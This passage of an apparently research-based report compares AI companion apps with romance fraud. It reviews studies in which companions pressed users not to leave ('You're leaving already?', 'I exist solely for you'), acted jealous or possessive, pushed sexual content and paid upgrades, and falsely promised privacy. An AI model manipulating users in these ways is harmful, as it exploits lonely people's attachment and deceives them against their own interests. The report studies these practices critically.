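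Someone had based that character on a figure from a book who has a mental illness, so the threat is poor evidence of what Character.AI wanted its product to do. The company still delivered the threat to her, though. She did not know the book, and the character had seemed a gentleman at first.

Chen and Hiniker group these behaviours as "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They include some older designs, such as "confirmshaming", in which a button's wording implies that declining an offer would be a disappointment. The term applies only if users act in the product's interest instead of their own, and it is impossible to tell from a transcript what they would otherwise have wanted. The woman who accepted the AI's proposal after the essay has been in that relationship for more than a year, and nothing in her account suggests that she regrets it. The term fits better where users objected,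 as with the jealous notifications.

The sample cannot show how common any of this is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to" hold on to users, but interviews with users cannot establish that. Five of the 16 participants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, whose makers did not sell them as romantic partners.

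### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

A goodbye is a convenient moment to test because the user has just said they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 23% contained a farewell. The share was about 12% in two collections of conversations with newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

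The researchers then used GPT-4o to play the user in six companion apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a well-being app from a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; across all 1,200 goodbyes, the rate is 31%. Earlier reports of the study give 43%, the figure in a previous draft. That figure may have left out Chai as well as Flourish, since the other four apps average 43.4%.

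GPT-4o played the users in these chats, although the abstract describes their goodbyes as "real farewells". It had instructions to keep each chat going with follow-up questions, then left after four exchanges, much earlier than most people who say goodbye. A friend might also say "You're leaving already?" to someone who left so abruptly. Replies of this kind made up a third of those the researchers counted as manipulative, so the audit may overstate how often real users are pressured to stay.

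User-written characters also complicate the findings from PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. The researchers picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply may have come from a character written to be possessive. Replika is more informative because the company supplies the companion. Nearly a third of Replika's replies still counted as manipulative.

### What the pressure achieves

De Freitas and colleagues also ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those the apps use. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

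In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines these results with the audit's. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit |
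|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not applicable | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
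| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the fear-of-missing-out message. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out message added about 82 seconds to the conversation, and "I exist solely for you" added about 26. The experiment also told people when to say goodbye, so it did not test Jessie's messages on people who had decided for themselves to leave.

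About three-quarters of the people who wrote again repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. For example, when a character grabbed one person's arm, that person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

Participants also rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short retorts. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", but perhaps only a small part of it. When the researchers repeated that test with another 1,160 people, they could attribute about 0.3 extra messages to curiosity, whereas the line had added more than three in the main experiment. Politeness may account for some of the rest, since it is rude to walk away from someone who has just asked to say one more thing.

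Intent to quit rose clearly for neglect, pressure to answer and restraint, but not for the other two tactics. Participants read only one exchange from an imaginary app, so their scores are a weak guide to whether people would quit a companion they had used for six months. If real users do react the same way, a company that watched for complaints would remove restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm, and keep "one more thing", because it holds people longest and annoys them least.

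"You're leaving already?" appeared about twice as often as the fear-of-missing-out message, although it was much less effective, so the apps do not look tuned to maximise messages after a goodbye. Imitation of human farewells, or the way users write characters, would explain the pattern at least as well as such tuning. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle what causes the behaviour.

### Appeals to the user's care

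In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that appeals such as "I exist solely for you" engage the user's caregiving system as well as their attachment system. In psychology, the attachment system leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, and the caregiving system leads them to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. Most accounts of attachment to AI concern the comfort people get from it, but a companion that acts hurt when the user leaves engages both systems. The user has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who appears to need them. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

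The idea helps to explain how AI companions differ from some other things people become attached to. A fan may love a celebrity, but the celebrity does not ask the fan for care, as pets, people and AI companions do. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to look after.

Romance fraudsters rely on the same impulse to care for someone when they invent a hospital bill. Judy worried about her fraudster when he went silent, so she was giving care as well as seeking it.

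The farewell experiment gives the theory little support. Of the five tactics, neglect was the plainest appeal for care, but it produced the fewest extra messages. Guilt, the feeling one would most expect, explained none of the effect. However, participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached. He also predicts that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users withdraw from other people. Neither prediction has experimental support yet.

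The woman who used Maoxiang described something close to what the theory predicts. After more than a year with her companion, she thought that he might need company more than she did, since he could only feel "alive" while they were talking. She remained concerned about him even though she suspected that some of his unprompted messages were the platform nudging her to chat.

### Affection levels and unprompted messages

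Grok's relationship levels are the most explicit example of stages in a companion product. Its companions Ani, an anime-style woman, and Valentine, her male counterpart, appeared in July 2025. According to Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, users unlock more sexual content as they rise through the levels, including the ability to undress Ani down to lingerie. Online guides say users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) says doing things the companion "likes" also raises the level.

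Testers using accounts that represented teenagers aged 13 to 17 received push notifications inviting them to continue conversations, including sexual ones. They also found companions that acted possessively and compared themselves favourably with the user's real friends.

Much of this was deliberate. For their Washington Post report, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained Ani's instructions, which told the model to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Another companion's instructions called for a connection that leaves users "wanting more right now". Two people told the reporters that Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. A company that writes jealousy into a character while tracking conversation time has something close to a plan, even if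 nobody there thinks of it as fraud.

Like the stages of a romance fraud, Grok's levels come in a fixed order, and a user must succeed at one to reach the next. But users can see the levels, as in many games, where players know roughly what they will get for their time. A fraud victim does not know that there are stages, and would leave on finding out.

### Users who want the drama

Some people enjoy a jealous character and may find Ani's temper entertaining. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it when it felt comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants easily spotted sexual role-play but often missed flattery. They were judging other people's conversations and might have judged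 their own differently.

Enjoying a scene is compatible with wanting to be able to stop it. Three users asked their companions to change and found that they would not:

- The Maoxiang user told her companion that she disliked how he turned every subject to sex. He answered that their relationship had reached that stage.
- The Character.AI user whose companion later threatened suicide told him to stop making sexual remarks over an imaginary dinner. He apologised and then started again.
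- A Grok user called Carlos told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimacy. She swore at him and expressed jealousy, and he eventually deleted his chat history.

Each of these users had said plainly that they wanted something else, so a wish for drama does not explain their cases. It is still a good explanation for many of the possessive messages that nobody complained about. Another Grok user, Vivian, told Conger that talking to Valentine every day had made her happier and that she had started writing poetry again.

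### Stages, or the same from the first day?

The table sets what researchers have observed in companion products against the main steps of a long romance fraud.

| Step in the fraud | In companion products | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for people with money who seem easy to influence | Absent | Weak: these studies did not look for it |
| A partner who fits the target's hopes | Present, though the user often chooses or builds the partner | Strong: a standard feature |
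| Early affection and growing intimacy | Present | Moderate: interviews, chat excerpts and Grok's levels |
| Separation from friends and family | Partly present | Weak: a few users and one product test |
| A crisis that calls for help | Partly present, as appeals for attention and reassurance | Moderate: interviews and the farewell audit |
| A return to grooming after a refusal | Partly present | Weak: one user's companion apologised, then resumed |
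| A late, costly request | Partly present | Weak here: one user's arguments with her companion used up her free messages |
| Resistance when the target tries to leave | Present | Strong for five apps at the end of a chat, weak for break-ups |

Separation from others is rated only "partly" because the companions differed. The BIMOBIMO companion said that the user's parents might not understand why a concert mattered to her, and promised to stand by her even if nobody else did. The Replika companion told its user that she should go out and talk to people, but added that she would always have it.

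The products mostly lack the fraudster's early restraint. The apps in the audit pleaded with strangers after four exchanges. In the repeat of the "one more thing" test, the message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it needed little or no prior relationship. Ani's character instructions called for jealousy from the start, without a period of courtship.

Some users did see their companions change. The Character.AI companion who seemed a gentleman later called his partner an idiot, and the Replika user grew closer to her companion as it learned about her. But a companion with a fixed character can also appear to escalate, because different occasions bring out different sides of it. For example, it may show jealousy only when there is a rival, or plead with the user to stay only when the user tries to break up. These occasions tend to come late in the relationship,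 even if the model would have responded the same way on the first evening.

One reported change looks both gradual and unplanned. Common Sense Media found that Good Rudi, a red panda and the only Grok companion meant for teenagers, began replying in adult companions' voices and with explicit sexual content after long conversations. The testers describe this as safety limits breaking down over time. This is a kind of escalation, but it followed the length of the conversation, and nothing suggests that it depended on how attached the user had become.

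The farewell audit cannot show whether products press users harder to stay as attachment grows, because it measured only how companions treat newcomers. De Freitas and colleagues opened a new account or a fresh conversation for every goodbye so that the apps' memory would not affect the results. To find out how the same companions treat someone who has talked to them every night for two months, researchers would have to keep the accounts open and say goodbye again.

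## Dependency in users: what trials and long-term studies find

An AI companion's pleading messages may keep a user in the chat for another minute, but that does not make the user dependent on it. To test for dependency, researchers have to follow people for weeks or months and, ideally, randomly assign the kind of AI each person talks to.

### Heavy use, reliance and attachment

Someone who spends three hours a day with ChatGPT at work is a heavy user, and someone who turns to an AI whenever they are upset relies on it. Neither is dependent unless they keep returning to the AI out of proportion to what they get from it.

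Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement, and they record harm separately. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Behaviours linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. The harm figure may be too low, because transcripts do not show what happens in the rest of a user's life. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat every sign of reliance as damage.

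Paul missed his invented partner even after learning of the fraud, but people also become attached to partners they have always known are artificial. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, dozens of users contacted the communication researcher Jaime Banks. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, many felt deep grief, although none of those Banks spoke to believed the chatbot was a person. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than a pet's. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

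Grief of this kind is evidence of attachment, not dependency. People also grieve for friends who did them nothing but good.

### Separating liking from wanting

The distinction between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it comes from research on addiction. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A gambler, for example, can feel drawn to a slot machine that is no longer much fun.

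Falling enjoyment does not by itself show dependency. Excitement also fades in good marriages, while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues accept this but argue that a maturing relationship should bring benefits, such as feeling understood, so they measured that as well.

In the trials, the researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. They applied a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes, to Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested five strengths of the vector, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as normal, and at +1 it expressed feelings, talked about itself and showed a strong interest in the user.

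Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a change of style midway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model, tested at slightly stronger settings than the trials used, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But steering the model to be warmer also made it much more sycophantic, so the trials cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

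In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how warm each person's AI was, whether the conversations covered emotional matters or government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

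### Less appeal, more sadness at parting

The table compares the warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm AI compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Warm AI fell by 0.17 per session, cold AI rose by 0.19 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed stable |
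| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, faster with warm AI |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, faster with warm AI |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Not tracked week by week |

Liking and wanting did diverge. People found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, they became sadder about the conversations ending. They also felt less understood, which counts against the comparison with a maturing marriage.

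The changes were small, however. The gap in appeal between the warm and cold AIs narrowed, but about half of that was because people came to like the cold AI more. The warm AI's appeal fell by about three points in a month. Sadness rose among users of the cold AI too, and most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the end of the study. Based on the estimated trends, warmth added less than three points to the rise in sadness over the month.

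Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that did not rely on people reporting their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once. But on average, people with a warm AI were no more likely to say goodbye than people with a cold one, so this result is better evidence for an effect of repeated contact than for an effect of warmth.

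Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. This differs from most addictions, in which a larger dose usually produces more dependence. The peak may matter commercially, because the typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, not far below it. A company that chose the version people found most engaging would also have chosen the one they became most attached to.

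Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI. People could easily tell whether it remembered them, so a failure to notice doesn't explain this result. When the AI remembered nothing, warmth increased how much people thought it remembered.

The month of conversations did not improve psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties. Users of warm and cold AI differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. The margins of error rule out average effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the results are also good evidence that a month of warm AI did the average user little harm. Conversations with the warm AI lifted users' mood, but the lift shrank over the month.

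Participants assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group had improved while the emotional group stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues interpret the difference as a possible missed benefit rather than direct harm.

### How many people showed the pattern

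Averages can hide a minority who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The last group showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. To express how much the warm AI added to this group, they used the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

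number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Warm AI affected one more person in every 23 than cold AI did, or about four extra people in 100. The difference was larger for people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI, which is the combination closest to real companionship. Compared with people who discussed policy with a cold AI, one more in every 11 was affected, or about nine extra people in 100.

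The researchers' odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people with a warm AI showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one, so most of the cases would have occurred with a cold AI too. The researchers did not compare either group with people who had no AI, so the result cannot show how many people AI companionship harms overall.

"Harm" is a strong word for this classification, which depends on the direction of each person's trend, not its size. Someone whose liking fell by two points while their sadness rose by two would count as harmed. The study measured wanting by participants' sadness at the end of the week, not by whether they kept coming back. Attendance revealed little about what they wanted because the researchers paid them to return.

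The trials are still the best evidence for the third step of the argument, that relationship-seeking behaviour makes some users dependent. They show that this behaviour can shift an early sign of dependency in the expected direction within a month, though they do not show anyone becoming as dependent as Vera was on her fraudster.

### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Studies in which people choose how much they talk to an AI are closer to ordinary life, but they make cause and effect harder to separate. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

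The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

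This link does not establish that the extra use caused the harm. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and also turned to ChatGPT more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study had no comparison group that went without one for the same 28 days. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far less than the two hours Judy spent with her fraudster each night.

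Another result from the same trial is stronger evidence of causation because it compares randomly assigned groups. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that among people assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, though, and participants may still have called a friend when something went wrong.

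Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion product, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more at the end. Those who used it more intensively later spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

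The indirect links between early use and later well-being were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Their direction is also uncertain because later use, time with other people and later well-being were all measured in the second survey. An unhappy person may have withdrawn from friends first and then turned to the app. Almost two-thirds of the original sample was missing by the second survey, mainly because people had left the recruitment site. Heavy users and people with higher initial well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjustment cannot recover the missing people's answers.

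Loneliness and AI use may increase each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

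Taking AI away is a more direct test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users and had them give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

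That result supports the idea that AI can displace human contact, but it is not evidence about companionship, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work or other practical tasks. The effect may have little to do with warmth or attachment, since people would also ask a cold but useful assistant instead of a colleague.

### Relief, null results and people who stop

There is good evidence that AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and three colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard was the main reason. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, the loneliest people benefited most. Over a week of daily use, people felt better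 after each session, but the benefit did not build up from day to day.

This is compatible with the British trials, in which participants' moods improved after conversations but their health had not changed after a month. Temporary relief can be worthwhile, but it also gives a lonely person a reason to come back every evening, whether or not the conversations help to resolve the loneliness.

Some products may help more. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being than students who did not get it. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said it had helped prevent their suicide. Those are users' own judgements, with no comparison group, but preventing even a few suicides would matter a great deal.

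Trial results depend on what the chatbot is compared with. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which first-year students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student or kept a short journal. The chatbot improved students' mood, but texting another student reduced loneliness more. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is serious, because a fellow student nearby is also a possible friend.

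In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Only 78 people completed the Replika condition, so the trial could have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies.

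Many people also use companions lightly or give them up. In a survey of 404 regular users cited in the Scientific American article, only 15% used a companion every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. In the Character.AI panel, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using the product. People who used it for companionship at the start were not significantly more or less likely to continue. In the British trials, 18.1% of participants came to like and want the AI less, which is how people normally tire of a product.

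### How the signs compare with those in fraud victims

The table takes the signs of dependency found in victims of romance fraud and sets each against the closest finding in AI users.

| Sign | Closest finding in AI users | Strength of evidence | Does it grow with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Emotional conversations led people to rely on the AI more between sessions | Moderate | Yes: the gap with policy conversations rose from 7 to 10 points in four weeks |
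| Tolerance | Daily time in the ChatGPT trial stayed at about five minutes | Weak evidence against it | No |
| Withdrawal | Sadness when conversations ended, and grief when Soulmate closed | Moderate | Yes, but mostly in the final week |
| Loss of control | Heavier ChatGPT users scored higher on problematic use | Weak: cause unclear | Unknown |
| Reduced involvement | People saw others more when they gave up AI assistants | Moderate for assistants, weak for companions | Unclear |
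| Falling enjoyment | Warm AI became less engaging | Good, but the change was small | Yes: about three points in a month |
| Persistence despite harm | No direct test | None | Unknown |

People did not come to need longer conversations, which could have been a sign of tolerance. But most participants in the ChatGPT trial used it for little more than the required five minutes, so few had reason to increase their use.

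The evidence on withdrawal is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in people's emotional state during two weeks without AI, which suggests that giving up a general assistant did not distress the average user. However, they recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week. This probably excluded people who could not bear to lose access, in whom withdrawal would be easiest to find.

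The difference in severity between fraud victims and AI users partly reflects whom researchers chose to study. Whitty interviewed people who had already fallen for a fraud, while Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults and gave them an AI they had not sought out. If one person in 50 became as attached as Judy and scored 50 points higher for sadness, the average would rise by only one point. A small average effect is therefore compatible with severe dependency in a few people, but it is not evidence of it.

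The most important gap is that none of these studies tested whether users could stop using an AI after being told it was making their lives worse. This kind of persistence was the clearest sign of dependency in fraud victims.

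## The ask: what is taken from users, and when

The ask is the fraudster's request for money. It usually comes after the victim has become attached, relies on a false promise, and grows over time. Anna paid $500, then $5,000, then $40,000 towards profits and a shared future that did not exist. Some frauds don't have all three features. Fiona's fraudster, for example, began with a very large request. Companies that offer AI companions also ask their users for money, and they receive users' time and confidences as well.

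### When companion apps ask for money

Most companion apps let people start for free and charge for extras. According to Scientific American, the fees in May 2025 tended to be $10 to $20 a month and bought more control over the companion's appearance, personality or voice. Replika users could chat for free but had to pay to make the companion a partner or spouse. Someone could therefore become attached to a free friend before being asked to pay for a romance.

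Many Replika users were asked to pay much sooner. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app, posted on the US Google Play Store from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then kept the 35,105 that a program classed as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800.

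In 93 of the 800 reviews (11.6%), users described romantic or sexual advances followed by an offer of a premium subscription. Some received a blurred but recognisable nude photograph, then an advertisement for the paid plan. At the seventh message, one reviewer got a prompt to view lingerie pictures because the companion "missed" them. A further code, for unusually early sexual behaviour, covered 79 reviews. The law researcher Claire Boine told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it said it missed her and offered a selfie.

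A request at the seventh message is closer to an advertisement than to a long fraud, because it uses the language of attachment before any attachment exists. The reviews probably over-represent early requests, since people who dislike an app tend to delete it quickly, and someone who paid happily after three months had no reason to write a negative review. The study is good evidence that Replika sold sex early to some users, but it is little help in estimating how often people paid later out of affection.

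It also gives little idea of how common the practice was. The 93 reviews are about six in every 10,000 collected. The true number must be higher, because the researchers discarded 51,730 reviews for their length and, of the rest, checked by hand only those the language model had flagged.

This ask was at least partly planned, since someone at Luka, Replika's maker, had to create the blurred photographs and link them to a subscription offer. The flirting may have had other causes. Namvarpour and colleagues note that by August 2021 Replika was using its own model, tuned on user feedback, and suggest this may have contributed to a rise in complaints. Complaints peaked in December 2022, when the app began offering erotic selfies from male characters as well as female ones.

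A cap on free messages can delay the request for money without the company having to work out which users are attached. The cap stops only people who talk a lot, so the request tends to reach them when they are most involved. Charging for memory would work in a similar way, because users in longer relationships have more to lose if the companion forgets.

### What the payment buys

A romance-baiting victim pays into an account that holds nothing, whereas a companion subscriber normally gets the voice, pictures or romantic mode on offer. Most subscriptions therefore lack this sign of a false promise.

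Some of the Replika reviewers, however, did not get what they had paid for. Some had paid for a "sibling" or "mentor" setting and still received sexual advances. Another paid $5 for a romantic partner and complained that the companion assaulted them in role-play. These users could see the fault at once and stop paying, whereas a fake trading site hides its victims' losses by showing them a growing balance.

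Misleading sales methods are more widespread. Rauh and colleagues went through five popular companion apps, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, with at least two researchers recording each app's dark patterns. They counted 87 cases in which an app gave false or misleading information, or hid or delayed information that users needed. That count depends on the researchers' judgement and mixes trivial cases with serious ones. In January 2025 three organisations complained to the FTC about Replika's advertising and design. Their allegations included faked testimonials and manipulative selling of upgrades, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

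### How much people pay

A fixed subscription does not grow, unlike a fraudster's series of demands. Spending on in-app currency can grow, because a user can keep buying more. Some of the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested have shops, and one, Linky, has daily tasks and slot-machine games. When an app sells virtual gifts, the user pays the company for a present to the company's own character. A fraudster may use a gift to test a victim's readiness to pay, and a company could in principle use its sales records in the same way, to identify likely spenders.

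Little is publicly known about the heaviest spenders, and averages would reveal little about them. Suppose 99 users pay $15 a month and one pays $1,500. The average is about $30, which looks harmless, yet one user supplies half the revenue. To find such people, researchers would need payment records and some measure of what each user could afford.

Ordinary subscribers pay far less than victims of romance fraud lose. The FBI's figures for 2025 work out at about $40,100 per complaint of romance fraud, which a subscriber paying $20 a month would take 167 years to spend. Even the FTC's typical loss of $2,020 would cover more than eight years of subscription. The gap is probably wider still for romance-baiting, much of which the FBI counts as investment fraud.

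### Time and confidences

Some apps make money directly from the time users spend on them. On HiWaifu, Rauh and colleagues had to watch a full-screen video advertisement whenever they opened a chat, and they saw a pop-up suggesting similar characters when they left. A company that shows advertisements this way earns more when users open more chats.

A flat subscription creates a different incentive. As PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, computing costs rise with every conversation. A subscriber who talks for three hours a night pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs the company more. The most profitable customer would be someone who seldom logs in but cannot bear to cancel. How a company charges therefore affects its reasons to encourage dependency.

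Users could lose more in time than in money. Someone who spent two hours a night with a companion, as Judy did with her fraudster, would spend 730 hours a year. Valued at $10 an hour, that is $7,300, about 30 times the yearly price of a $20-a-month subscription. But only the hours that users would rather have spent on something else should count as a loss, and the trials of AI companionship have not measured those.

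Confidences are harder to value. A fraudster uses what a victim reveals to choose a suitable story, while a companion product uses what a user reveals to give more personal replies, and the company may also train its models on it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Character.AI acknowledges training on users' interactions. Telling a secret does no harm by itself, because the person still has it afterwards. The harm comes if someone later reads or uses it in a way the person would not have accepted.

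Disclosure can have all three marks of the fraudster's ask. It deepens as the relationship does. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed moved from work tasks to intimate subjects. Disclosure can also rest on a false promise. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told two consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones found the exchange in a court notice from state attorneys general. This was one test conversation, and nothing in it suggests that the company wrote the line, but a user who believed it would have confided under a false assurance of privacy.

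Regulators have begun to treat this kind of data as something a company can wrongly take. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million. Mills reports that one reason was the company's lack of a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data.

### "Subscribers get what they paid for"

The defence of companion companies is that they state a price, the user knows what it buys, the app delivers it, and either side can stop at the end of the month. On this view the payment is a fair exchange rather than extraction. The user's attachment doesn't make it unfair, just as a fan's love of a football club doesn't make a season ticket a swindle. People have also long paid for intimacy or for help in finding it. Chen and Hiniker list escort services, dating apps and dating coaches among the precedents.

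This is convincing for a single month, but over several years the user builds up a shared history with the companion and a character shaped by their disclosures, and usually only the company can supply these. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that the customer cannot move to a rival without giving up something valuable. A company that controls what its customers are attached to can raise the price, or change, close or sell the product.

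#### A price rise after attachment

Suppose several companion apps each charge $10 a month, and each is worth $15 a month to a new user. After a year, the app a user chose is worth $60 a month to them because of the shared history, while a rival is still worth $15. The app's company then raises its price to $50. The user stays, because paying $50 for something worth $60 is better than paying $10 for something worth $15.

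Each payment still buys what the company says it does. But the user pays the extra $40 a month only because of the attachment, which their own time and confidences helped to create. A new user who knew about the price rise in advance would have chosen a rival that promised to keep its price at $10. As in a fraud, the request comes late and grows, but it involves no false promise unless the company suggested that the price would stay low.

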